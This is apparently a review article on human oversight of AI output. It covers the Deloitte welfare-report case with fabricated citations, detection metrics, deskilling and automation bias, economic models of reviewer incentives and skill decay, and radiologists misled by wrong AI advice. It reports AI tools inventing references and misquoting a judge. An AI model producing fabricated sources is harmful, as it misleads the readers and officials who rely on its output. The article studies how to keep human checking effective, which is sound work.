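# Reviewer Expertise and Deskilling in Human Checking of AI Output

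## What a human reviewer of AI output has to do

A human reviewer of AI output accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. For example, radiologists go over scans that software has marked, programmers read code that a model wrote, and officials sign off reports that consultants drafted with AI help. Reviewers can draw on knowledge of how AI systems fail and on domain competence, which is knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the output. Organisations typically give the job to domain experts or to people trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025).

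A human check protects people only from the errors the reviewer can catch. A reviewer who knows little about the subject may be unable to tell a false claim from a true one. When AI takes over the routine work, experts may lose their knowledge, and their successors may never acquire it.

### A report with invented references

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the computer systems behind automated penalties in its welfare system. The 237-page report cost A$440,000. On 1 July 2025, three days before final delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults in the draft. Nine entries concerned broken links and three concerned page numbers, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released under freedom-of-information law. None of the entries concerned whether the cited works existed. Several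 did not, and the report also quoted a federal judge from two paragraphs that the court order does not contain.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, immediately suspected a footnote that credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law, with a book on welfare administration. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that he had never heard of the book and that its title sounded preposterous. He went on to find up to 20 errors. A reader outside the field would see a real professor, a real publisher and a plausible title in the same footnote. Rudge was able to spot the problem so quickly almost entirely because he knew the field.

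Finding independent evidence is a different kind of work. Anyone with a library catalogue and a few hours can check whether a cited book exists. The department later checked each reference this way, marking it as accurate or in need of review. Deloitte had cited one 2017 Ombudsman's report five times under the wrong number. The department caught the mistake in three places but marked the other two citations as accurate, even though the right number appeared a few rows higher in the same table. One repeated mistake is no basis for a general error rate, but it shows that setting aside time for checking does not guarantee that errors will be caught.

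The reviewer then has to judge what the evidence means. Crawford settled one question by confirming that the works under her name did not exist. It was harder to judge the citation of Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar whose real article Deloitte had cited under a wrong title. The academic who alerted the press said that in the article Carney argues against the position Deloitte used it to support. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature" and said that Carney objects to rigid systems, whereas it had proposed flexible ones. A catalogue search can't resolve that disagreement, so a reviewer has to read the article and know the debate it belongs to. The reviewer also has to weigh how much an error matters. Rudge thought the misquoted judge was worse than the invented books, because the report was in effect an audit of legal compliance. Deloitte maintained that the corrections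 did not change its findings or recommendations (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

The last step is overruling the output. Rudge's knowledge did not let him do this because he had no power over the report, so he went to the media. The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, did have that power, and in a September 2025 letter it demanded corrections and the return of the final payment, A$97,587.11. According to the letter, Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and had accepted that these tools "likely contributed" to the errors. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) covers a similar case, and Cawley (2026), in *Accenture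 accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, relays an allegation of as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of these steps as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. Monitoring fails if the person cannot get the relevant information, does not notice it, or misreads it. Intervening takes authority, skill, enough time to act, and willingness. A reviewer with full power to reject may seldom use it where productivity targets reward quick acceptance. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers with competence, training and authority. The Australian case shows why one of these is not enough, because in July 2025 the person who could see the problem was not among the people who could act on it.

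### Measuring how well a reviewer detects errors

A reviewer can miss errors or reject correct outputs. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but also rejects every correct output.

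Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, combines the two. Suppose every claim gives the reviewer some feeling of wrongness, weak or strong. For correct claims these feelings form a bell curve around a low average, and for false claims they form a second bell curve of the same width around a higher one. The reviewer rejects whatever feels worse than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations:

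d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, below which that share of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.05) is −1.645 and z(0.90) is 1.28. A reviewer who rejects claims at random rejects correct and incorrect claims at the same rate, so their d′ is zero.

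Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and both wrongly reject 5 percent of the correct ones. One catches half of the false claims, for a d′ of 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. The other catches 90 percent, for a d′ of 2.926. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist and an AI safety researcher, uses the same pair of values. The table also includes the weaker reviewer with a stricter threshold and someone who accepts everything.

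| Reviewer | False claims caught | False claims passed | Correct claims rejected | Decisions that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50 percent | 25 | 25 | 47.5 | 92.8% | 1.645 |
| Catches 90 percent | 45 | 5 | 47.5 | 94.8% | 2.926 |
| Weaker reviewer, stricter threshold | 39.5 | 10.5 | 190 | 80.0% | 1.645 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | undefined |

When errors are rare, a reviewer who accepts everything can make the largest share of right decisions while catching no errors. Overall accuracy is then close to useless as a measure of review, and a study that reports only accuracy gives little evidence of whether reviewers caught any errors.

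The weaker reviewer can also catch more false claims by using a stricter threshold, without knowing any more than before. If they reject 20 percent of correct claims instead of 5, they catch 79 percent of the false ones, up from 50. They also wrongly reject 142.5 more claims, each of which somebody has to look into. So a higher detection rate is not by itself proof that a training course or a new display has made people better at telling correct claims from false ones.

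Even the stronger reviewer is wrong in slightly more than half of their rejections (47.5 out of 92.5). If the AI improves until only 10 claims in 1,000 are false, the same reviewer correctly rejects 9 claims and wrongly rejects 49.5. As the AI improves, doubting its claims therefore looks to the reviewer more like a waste of time.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which claims are false. Nobody knows this in live work, so testers often plant known errors in otherwise verified material. Gan and Gan point out that such a test measures detection only of the kinds of error planted. They also estimate that with 100 false and 100 correct cases, the standard error of the weaker reviewer's d′ is about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish the two reviewers here but not to detect a slight decline in one of them. The d′ score also doesn't measure how long a decision took or whether the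 reviewer had enough authority for it to be upheld.

### Why an error gets through

Four reviewers could each approve the footnote to Crawford's nonexistent book for a different reason, and the file would show the same approved footnote each time. The first never studied administrative law. The second practised it for years but has lately done nothing except approve AI drafts and no longer remembers who wrote what. The third knows the literature well but had only twenty minutes to review 237 pages. The fourth also knows the literature and had a slight doubt, but let the footnote stand because the software had supplied a complete citation.

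The lawyer who has forgotten is an example of deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is when someone never learns the field because AI did the work that would have taught them. Natali, Marconi and colleagues call this "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* and see trainees as most exposed, since young doctors learn by taking on harder and harder cases under supervision. People can also lack the knowledge for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a manager who never trained in law.

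A reviewer who defers to the software shows automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong automated advice or to miss problems the system did not point out. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found the bias in both experts and novices and found that training and instructions had not prevented it. Automation bias can look just like carelessness, but a careless reviewer would miss the error even with the software switched off, while a deferring one might well have caught it.

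Testing reviewers on fresh cases, without AI and with plenty of time, can help show why they miss errors, because their unaided performance shows what they know. If they do poorly, only an earlier measurement of the same people can show whether they lost the skill or never had it. If they do well but still miss errors in ordinary work, the problem is attention, workload or deference to the AI. Few studies make all of these comparisons. Gan and Gan raise this problem for colonoscopy, where doctors' unaided detection fell after AI was introduced. They note that an observational comparison alone cannot separate lost skill from changed effort.

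The distinction matters in practice because refresher courses do nothing for a competent lawyer who has only twenty minutes, and extra hours do little for a reader who cannot recognise a wrong answer. Yet researchers often blur it. Among the medical papers that Natali and colleagues reviewed, some treat over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling and others treat it as the result. Their systematic review covered only 22 papers, many of them interview studies, conceptual reviews and opinion pieces, and they consider conclusive evidence limited. They also allow that AI can teach skills when designers build it as a tutor.

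### The origin of the worry about lost practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits wears away the skill needed to supervise it. She wrote that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

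Both duties draw on skills that the old job maintained. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Knowledge also depends on use. People quickly retrieve what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators are called to take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations "cannot be expected to have", a problem she described well before it was called never-skilling.

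Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, a human has no clear basis for judging its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) makes the same point about AI, where the people whose imperfections the system was meant to overcome end up overseeing it.

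Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to someone checking a report. Her operators had seconds or minutes, and their computers worked faster than anyone could follow. She granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and a reviewer who doubts a footnote has time to look for the book. Checking a citation is also far easier than writing a legal analysis, so the "impossible task" is often possible for a reviewer. Her point about practice still applies, because Rudge's instant suspicion came from years of reading in his field, and a catalogue helps only if the reviewer thinks to check it. But she was making an argument, supported by scattered studies of plant operators and pilots. She predicted that skill would fade but gave no figure for how much or how fast.

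Her main remedy was practice, either a short period of hands-on control in every shift or time on a simulator. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors in a reviewer's daily work carries some of the same risk. She expected training to be needed most where the automation worked best, because operators who rarely have to step in get little practice at it.

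## Economic models of checking effort and reviewer skill

Since Bainbridge wrote, economists and management researchers have built models in which a reviewer decides how hard to check and an employer decides how much skill to pay for. These models can show what follows if people respond sensibly to incentives, but not how large an effect is in any real workplace, because the modellers choose the numbers. They are interesting because careless checking and fading skill occur in them even when nobody is biased or short-sighted.

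### The price of a careful check

Suppose an AI output is wrong with probability p. A careful check takes time and attention worth c to the reviewer and catches a share h of the errors. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked carefully, so it pays a bonus B whenever the final output turns out to be correct.

A reviewer who approves everything unread collects the bonus with probability 1 − p. A careful reviewer collects it with probability 1 − p(1 − h), because the final output is then wrong only if the AI erred and the check missed it. Checking therefore raises the chance of a bonus by p·h, and it is worth the reviewer's trouble only if

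B ≥ c / (p·h)

If a check costs the reviewer $1 and catches 80 percent of errors, the bonus has to be at least $12.50 per output when the AI errs 10 percent of the time, and at least $125 when it errs 1 percent of the time. At the 1 percent rate, a reviewer who checks nothing still collects the bonus on 99 outputs out of 100, so the employer is mostly paying the reviewer for the AI's accuracy.

This simplified formula leaves out false alarms and assumes that the reviewer cares only about money and knows exactly how often the AI errs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) drops that last assumption and studies workers who misjudge what the AI can do. In the simplified formula, a reviewer who believes the AI errs half as often as it does will want twice the bonus. The employer also has to find out which outputs were wrong. If half of the errors are never discovered, the necessary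 bonus doubles again.

The next table compares four arrangements, assuming an error costs the employer $20,000 if it gets through. The amounts are averages per output.

| AI error rate | Review | Pay for checking | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 1% | Careful, and the employer can see the effort | $1 | $40 | $41 |
| 1% | Careful, in return for a bonus | $124.75 | $40 | $164.75 |
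| 2% | Careful, in return for a bonus | $62.25 | $80 | $142.25 |

An employer who could watch the reviewer work would choose the better AI and pay $1 for each check, for a total cost of $41. An employer who can't watch is better off with the AI that errs twice as often. If an error costs only $2,000, the employer who can't watch won't pay for review at all. A careful check with the better AI would still save $16 on average for $1 of effort, but the employer would have to spend $124.75 to get it.

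Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". In their model, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the AI fails rarely and unpredictably, and the failures can be expensive. Reviewers have to spend effort on outputs that are almost always right, and the pay needed to motivate them rises sharply as the AI improves. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". In the model, a rational firm may decide against combining people and AI even where the combination would produce the best outcome. It can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. It can also prefer a less reliable AI because people stay more engaged with it, as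 in the bottom row of the table.

In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey suggests that a firm may want to leave a decision with a person even when the AI would decide better, because people pay more attention when the decision is theirs. Here too, a better AI can leave the firm worse off if its staff put in less effort in response.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that no bonus based only on the accuracy of ordinary work can completely solve the problem. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, expected pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p, and the paper treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of this. Random spot checks don't help, because errors are as rare in the sample as in the rest of the work. More elaborate schemes, such as a reward for accuracy over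 a whole batch, still require pay to grow without limit as p approaches zero, but the minimum proved for them is much lower. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, this minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which doubles when the error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while 1/p grows tenfold. The 1/p formula may therefore overstate how quickly review becomes unaffordable.

Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can never fall below zero, and their result depends heavily on this. A $125 fine for each wrong output gives the reviewer the same incentive as a $125 bonus for each correct one. With an AI that errs 1 percent of the time, a careful reviewer passes a wrong output only twice in 1,000, so the fines would average 25 cents per output. Few people would risk a $125 fine on a task worth a dollar or two. But professionals who can lose a licence or be sued already face a similar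 penalty, so the paradox should be weaker for them than for someone who labels images by the piece. It also weakens for anyone who minds being wrong. A doctor who would give up $125 to avoid harming a patient will check without a bonus. Knowledge at Wharton maintains that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that is a prediction about how people behave, which the model can't confirm or refute.

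Predictable errors are much cheaper to review. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs. If the errors could be anywhere, the formula puts the cost of motivating careful review at $124,750. If all ten fall among 100 outputs that reviewers can recognise in advance, the error rate within that group is 10 percent and the cost is $1,225. Knowledge at Wharton therefore advises firms to look for AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Cachon calls judging which tasks to leave to the AI a "third skill", beyond reviewing and fixing its output, and gives the example of a radiologist who knows which conditions the software reads well. Yin and colleagues instead propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors, because the employer decides how common those are.

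### How skill affects the decision to check

The share of errors that a careful check catches depends partly on the reviewer's competence in the domain, and so does the incentive to check. Suppose an AI errs 10 percent of the time, a careful check takes effort that reviewers value at $1, and the employer pays a $15 bonus for each error caught. A reviewer who can catch 80 percent of errors needs a bonus of $12.50 to make checking worthwhile, so they check. A colleague who can catch only 40 percent needs $25, so they approve everything unread and catch no errors, despite having half the first reviewer's ability.

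*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work they hand over, so the best choice is nearly always to hand over everything or nothing. Two workers who differ only slightly in ability can therefore work in completely different ways.

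In the paper's main illustration, the AI gets a task right 65 percent of the time and an unaided worker 75 percent. A worker who is slow and poor at checking still gains by handing over everything unchecked, because it saves them so much effort. The share of their work that is correct then falls from 75 to 65 percent, which hurts their employer. Good checkers can become more valuable to the employer than they were before AI. A better AI can leave the employer worse off, because some workers respond by handing over too much.

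Such a worker can look like someone with automation bias, but they have judged correctly whether checking is worth the effort, so they would learn nothing new from a warning about over-reliance. Different pay, an easier way to check or better knowledge of the subject could change their decision.

### Skill as something that wears out

In these models of effort the reviewer's skill stays the same. Gan and Gan treat it as a stock that an organisation has to keep renewing. A share q of it survives from one period to the next, and practice and training add to what survives:

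next period's skill = q × this period's skill + new skill from practice and training

They measure skill by its contribution to the square of d′, because independent sources of evidence add up on that scale. In their model, the sources are evidence that anyone could use without special training, the reviewer's specialist skill, and an automated checker while it is running. If these contribute 0.25, 2.46 and 6.25, the total is 8.96, so d′ is 2.99, and a team that wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct outputs catches 91.1 percent of errors. If the checker fails, the total drops to 2.71 and the team catches 50 percent.

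Extra evidence adds little when there is already plenty. If a team with very little specialist skill (0.48 on this scale) gains one more unit, its detection rate rises from 21 to 37 percent without a checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent with a checker worth 16 units. A sensible manager who weighs the cost of practice against a gain of 0.2 percentage points will cut practice, and will cut it further as the checker improves.

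Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. Each organisation loses 15 percent of its skill per period. The checkers are unavailable a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The organisations bear the full cost of every missed error and know that skill decays, so none neglects training by mistake or at someone else's expense. The table shows each organisation after its checker has worked for a long time, and then after the checker fails.

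| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Caught with checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works, but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 percent when it fails. People with no specialist training would catch 12.6 percent, so the organisation has little expertise left by then. The organisation gives up practice before training because the first hours of training cost less than taking people off automated work.

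All of these figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration rather than measured in a workplace. The model also doesn't specify how long a period is. The organisation with the strongest checker takes ten periods to come within about six points of the one with the weakest, a delay that is much more serious if a period is a year than if it is a week.

The prediction also depends on skill and checker being substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less useful. Some tools instead complement skill, so that each makes the other more valuable. For example, software that finds an obscure court ruling is most useful to a reviewer who can interpret it. Skill and checker can also become complements when an organisation tolerates very few false alarms. In Gan and Gan's equations, this can happen only if the limit on false alarms is below 2.28 percent and the team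 catches fewer than half of the errors.

This happens because a team under such a strict limit rejects only what looks terrible, and most errors don't look that bad. As errors get closer to the rejection threshold, the same amount of additional evidence catches more of them. With a false-alarm limit of 1 percent, raising the square of d′ from 1 to 2 adds 8.9 percentage points to the detection rate, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 9.5. Even under this limit, a better checker still reduces spending on skill if the existing checker catches at least half of the errors without specialist help. Within the model, the prediction therefore holds quite generally for good checkers.

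### Getting through an interruption

An organisation whose checker has just failed can quickly catch more errors by using a stricter threshold. In the illustration, the organisation with the strongest checker raises its detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 percent if it lets false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent, but its staff then hold back four times as many correct outputs. Where an error does much more harm than a delay, the stricter threshold is worth using, and an organisation that plans to use it needs less skill in reserve. Catching 90 percent of errors without the checker takes 8.31 units of skill at a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 4.26 at 20 percent.

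Retraining takes longer. Suppose the organisation needs a certain amount of skill, K*, throughout an interruption, and new training first has an effect L periods after the interruption begins. Skill keeps fading in the meantime, so the organisation has to start with at least

q^−(L−1) × K*

Gan and Gan give an example in which the requirement is 1, skill fades by 10 percent per period, and training takes four periods to have an effect. An organisation that starts with 1 meets the requirement in the first period, but its skill then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To meet the requirement in all four periods, it has to start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372, a reserve of 37 percent. If training took ten periods, it would have to start with 2.58. The organisation can start with less if it has trainees who are about to qualify, if it can hire experienced people in time, or if staff regain skill by working without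 the checker.

This rule is only arithmetic, so it holds regardless of how managers behave or whether AI caused the loss of skill. It is hard to apply because few organisations have any reason to measure q and L until they need them.

The value of skill also depends on whether outages tend to persist. Gan and Gan consider a middle checker that is down a fifth of the time. They value the first unit of skill at 2.46 if an outage in one period does not make another more likely in the next. If outages tend to persist, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. An organisation whose checker fails rarely but for a long time therefore has the least reason to invest in skill while the checker still works, even though it will need that skill most when the checker fails.

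### Why an employer might keep people practising

AI writes about three-quarters of Google's new code, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) open *Managing the Human Fallback* with this example and ask how much work a firm should still route through its staff. They call this share "engagement", which includes hands-on work, close review and cases that the AI passes to a person. They study workers who perform worse than a working AI, so engaging them reduces output today. The firm benefits later, when the AI fails and the worker has to take over.

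In their model, workers lose skill when they leave the task to a functioning AI, and they learn by staying involved with an AI that sometimes fails. The level of engagement at which skill holds steady is

γ / (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate at which skill erodes, φ is the rate at which people learn, and π is the probability that the AI fails. With γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5, values that Singh and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, a worker has to stay engaged in 86 percent of the work if the AI fails 10 percent of the time. If it fails 1 percent of the time, the figure is 98 percent. A more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they need more practice to stay where they are.

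*The Institutional Window* (2026) applies this formula to radiology and finds that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from the AI, which would leave a hospital little use for the software. But this result assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. *The Institutional Window* also relaxes that assumption. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure, the 98 percent in the example above falls to 54 percent. More reliable AI still requires more practice, unless both teach the same amount, but the amount of practice is far more manageable. How much reviewers learn from correct outputs is therefore among the most important unknowns in these models, and only experiments can measure it.

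As the AI becomes more reliable, workers need more practice to keep their skills, but their employer wants to provide less. A firm whose staff can't leave keeps them engaged only as insurance, and it needs less insurance when the AI is more reliable. The firm gives most of the practice to its least skilled workers, because they gain the most from it and have lower wages. It stops providing practice once they are good enough to take over in an emergency.

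The pattern can reverse when workers can move between firms. Singh and colleagues assume that firms pay similar wages for similar skill, so firms compete for staff through what their jobs teach. Extra skill is worth most on the labour market to people who already have a lot of it. Firms therefore shift practice towards the best of the workers whom the AI still outperforms, and beginners can lose out. If workers care little about what a job teaches, mobility discourages training because the firm pays for skill that a competitor may get to use, a problem the economist Gary Becker analysed in 1962.

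Mobility also changes how firms respond to better AI. They offer more practice when the AI produces better work, since workers in this model then have more to learn. Greater reliability can lead firms to offer more practice or less. In one numerical example, practice peaks when the AI fails about half the time, though firms would be unlikely to buy such an unreliable tool.

Singh and colleagues measure skill as how much of a task someone can complete correctly alone, which is related to, but different from, the ability to catch another party's errors. They also assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, so their model can't describe a leading expert whose skill declines after years of approving drafts. Gan and Gan's model can, and it reaches its prediction for a different reason, which is that their reviewers contribute something while the checker is running.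 In Singh and colleagues' model of a single firm, improving the work an AI produces when it functions doesn't change how much practice the firm provides, but lowering its chance of failure does. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find a similar tension in their model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, where more AI assistance can reduce productivity once people's skill depends on how they work.

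### Where the next reviewers come from

An employer in these models can always buy more skill at a price, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, worry that there may be nobody left to train. In their model of the whole economy, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result hardly falls, because it depends on human time and on experience that takes years to build. AI can then cheaply do more and more work that is too expensive for people to check. Firms have an incentive to use AI for this work anyway, since they keep the gains while other people bear some of the harm.

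Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of verifiers to shrink at the same time, for two reasons. First, people become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs also stops producing future reviewers. They call this the "missing junior loop", and it amounts to never-skilling across a whole profession. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, because it can hope to hire people other firms have trained. The second reason, the "codifier's curse", affects existing experts. They turn what they know into training data, which makes sense for each of them individually, and the AI that learns from it then replaces them.

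The argument fits some of what happened early on. As Catalini and colleagues point out, the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. But the effort needed to verify output varies enormously, even among the citations in Deloitte's report. Their framework accounts for this with a separate category for work that is easy to automate and practical to check. How much work falls into each category is an empirical question. Catalini and colleagues also expect simulated practice with AI to help people learn faster, which would counteract the missing junior loop.

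Catalini and colleagues disagree most sharply with the other models about using AI to check AI. They call it a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the system that checks may have the same blind spots as the system that wrote the output. Gan and Gan assume that the checker's evidence is independent of the reviewer's, which allows their contributions to add up. If the reviewer and the checker both miss an invented citation for the same reason, using both is barely better than using one. The 99.3 percent would then be too high, and an expert who makes different mistakes from the machine would be worth more than the model implies.

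### When losing the skill is the right choice

There is a serious case for letting human skill decline. In Gan and Gan's simulation of three organisations, the one with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors over the long run, counting the periods when the checker is down. The one with the weakest checker has more skilled staff, because they practise constantly, but it misses 15.0 percent. When all three start with the same stock of skill, the combined cost of errors and upkeep per period is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the strongest. If the goal is to prevent harm, and the checker prevents more of it than practice does, then practice for its own sake leaves some people exposed to harm that the checker would have prevented. Gan and Gan find no general justification in their model for giving people as much of the work as possible.

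The case depends on several conditions, one of which is that the organisation pays for the harm it causes. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears all of the harm keeps 2.46 units of skill and catches 50 percent of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps 0.57 units and catches 23 percent. Liability law can narrow that gap, provided the victims can find out what went wrong.

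Another condition is that errors are no more common when the checker is down. This is doubtful, since a change to a computer system can both introduce errors and disable the checker. During interruptions, the simulated organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3 percent of errors, and the one with the weakest checker misses 23.0 percent. If each organisation's practice stays the same, errors would have to be about 2.7 times as common during interruptions as at other times before the strongest checker lost its overall advantage. That margin is fairly wide for ordinary accidents, but it does not protect against an attacker who waits for the checker to fail.

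Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, objects to comparing error rates. He argues that the number of serious failures is what matters in fields where a mistake can do severe or irreversible harm, and that this number rises whenever the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls. If an AI halves the error rate and triples the number of court filings, there are 50 percent more bad filings. Naito is writing about patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like.

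His objection is a good reason to limit volume, but it gives little support to the idea that skilled reviewers could cope. Review works only while the number of submissions, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within the time reviewers have. Naito calculates that if this load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays when they fall behind by only 2.6 years.

The strongest reason to keep more skill than would minimise expected cost is that an organisation may care about its worst days as well as its average. An organisation that minimises expected cost keeps less skill for an interruption the less likely it is. It could instead set a minimum standard, such as requiring that staff can catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. That requirement stays the same however rare interruptions become, and the organisation can set it without estimating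 how often they happen, which it can rarely do from its own records.

Gan and Gan calculate the cost of this standard. It adds nothing for the organisations with the weakest and middle checkers, which already meet it. For the organisation with the strongest checker, it adds 0.106 per period, or about 15 percent, bringing the total to 0.807. That is still a third below the cost with the middle checker. In this illustration, an organisation can have the best checker and a usable reserve of skill for less than it would pay with a worse checker. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to adopt the standard voluntarily, because the standard adds more to its own costs.

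Stricter standards require far more skill. To catch 90 percent of errors without its checker, at the usual false-alarm rate, the organisation with the middle checker would need about 3.4 times the skill it holds. To catch 99 percent, it would need 6.3 times as much. At that level, a second, independent checker may be cheaper than more training. Some organisations can also stop work and wait until the checker is available again. A consultancy that loses its citation checker can deliver a report a week late, so it has little need for staff who can work without the software, but a hospital can't wait a week to read emergency scans.

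## Experiments with doctors shown wrong AI advice

The economic models assume that a more knowledgeable reviewer catches more errors, and experiments can test this. Researchers take cases with known answers, attach AI advice to each one, and make some of the advice wrong. Clinicians then work through the cases without knowing which advice is wrong, and the researchers compare how often junior and senior doctors reach the right answer despite the wrong advice. Planting errors lets researchers use far fewer cases, because if an AI errs once in 100 scans, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 scans to see 12 errors.

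Medicine has the best data of this kind because it has agreed answers and formal ranks. For example, in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) counted a mammogram as showing cancer only if a biopsy had confirmed it, and as normal only if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis in the next two years. Hospitals also sort doctors into residents, who are still training in a specialty, and attendings or consultants, who have finished. Researchers can use these ranks as a rough measure of domain competence. Grading readers of the Deloitte report would be much harder, since Deloitte and its critics disagreed about what Carney's article implied.

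### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying what a breast image shows. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

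| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The very experienced readers had over 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and Dratsch was surprised that wrong advice affected even them. With wrong advice, the middle group did only slightly better than the beginners. When the advice was correct, all three groups scored within three points of each other, so a hospital that assessed its radiologists only when the software was right would have little idea which of them could catch its errors.

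The same figures give a rough measure of how well the readers told wrong advice from right. A reader who gave a wrong rating after correct advice must have rejected that advice, so the false-alarm rates were 20.3, 18.7 and 17.7 percent, from least to most experienced. The detection rates were at least 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent. These are minimums because they count only readers who gave the right category, and some may have rejected a wrong category but chosen another wrong one. At these minimum rates, d′ is about 0 for the inexperienced readers, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. An inexperienced reader was about as likely to reject correct advice as to replace wrong advice with the right category.

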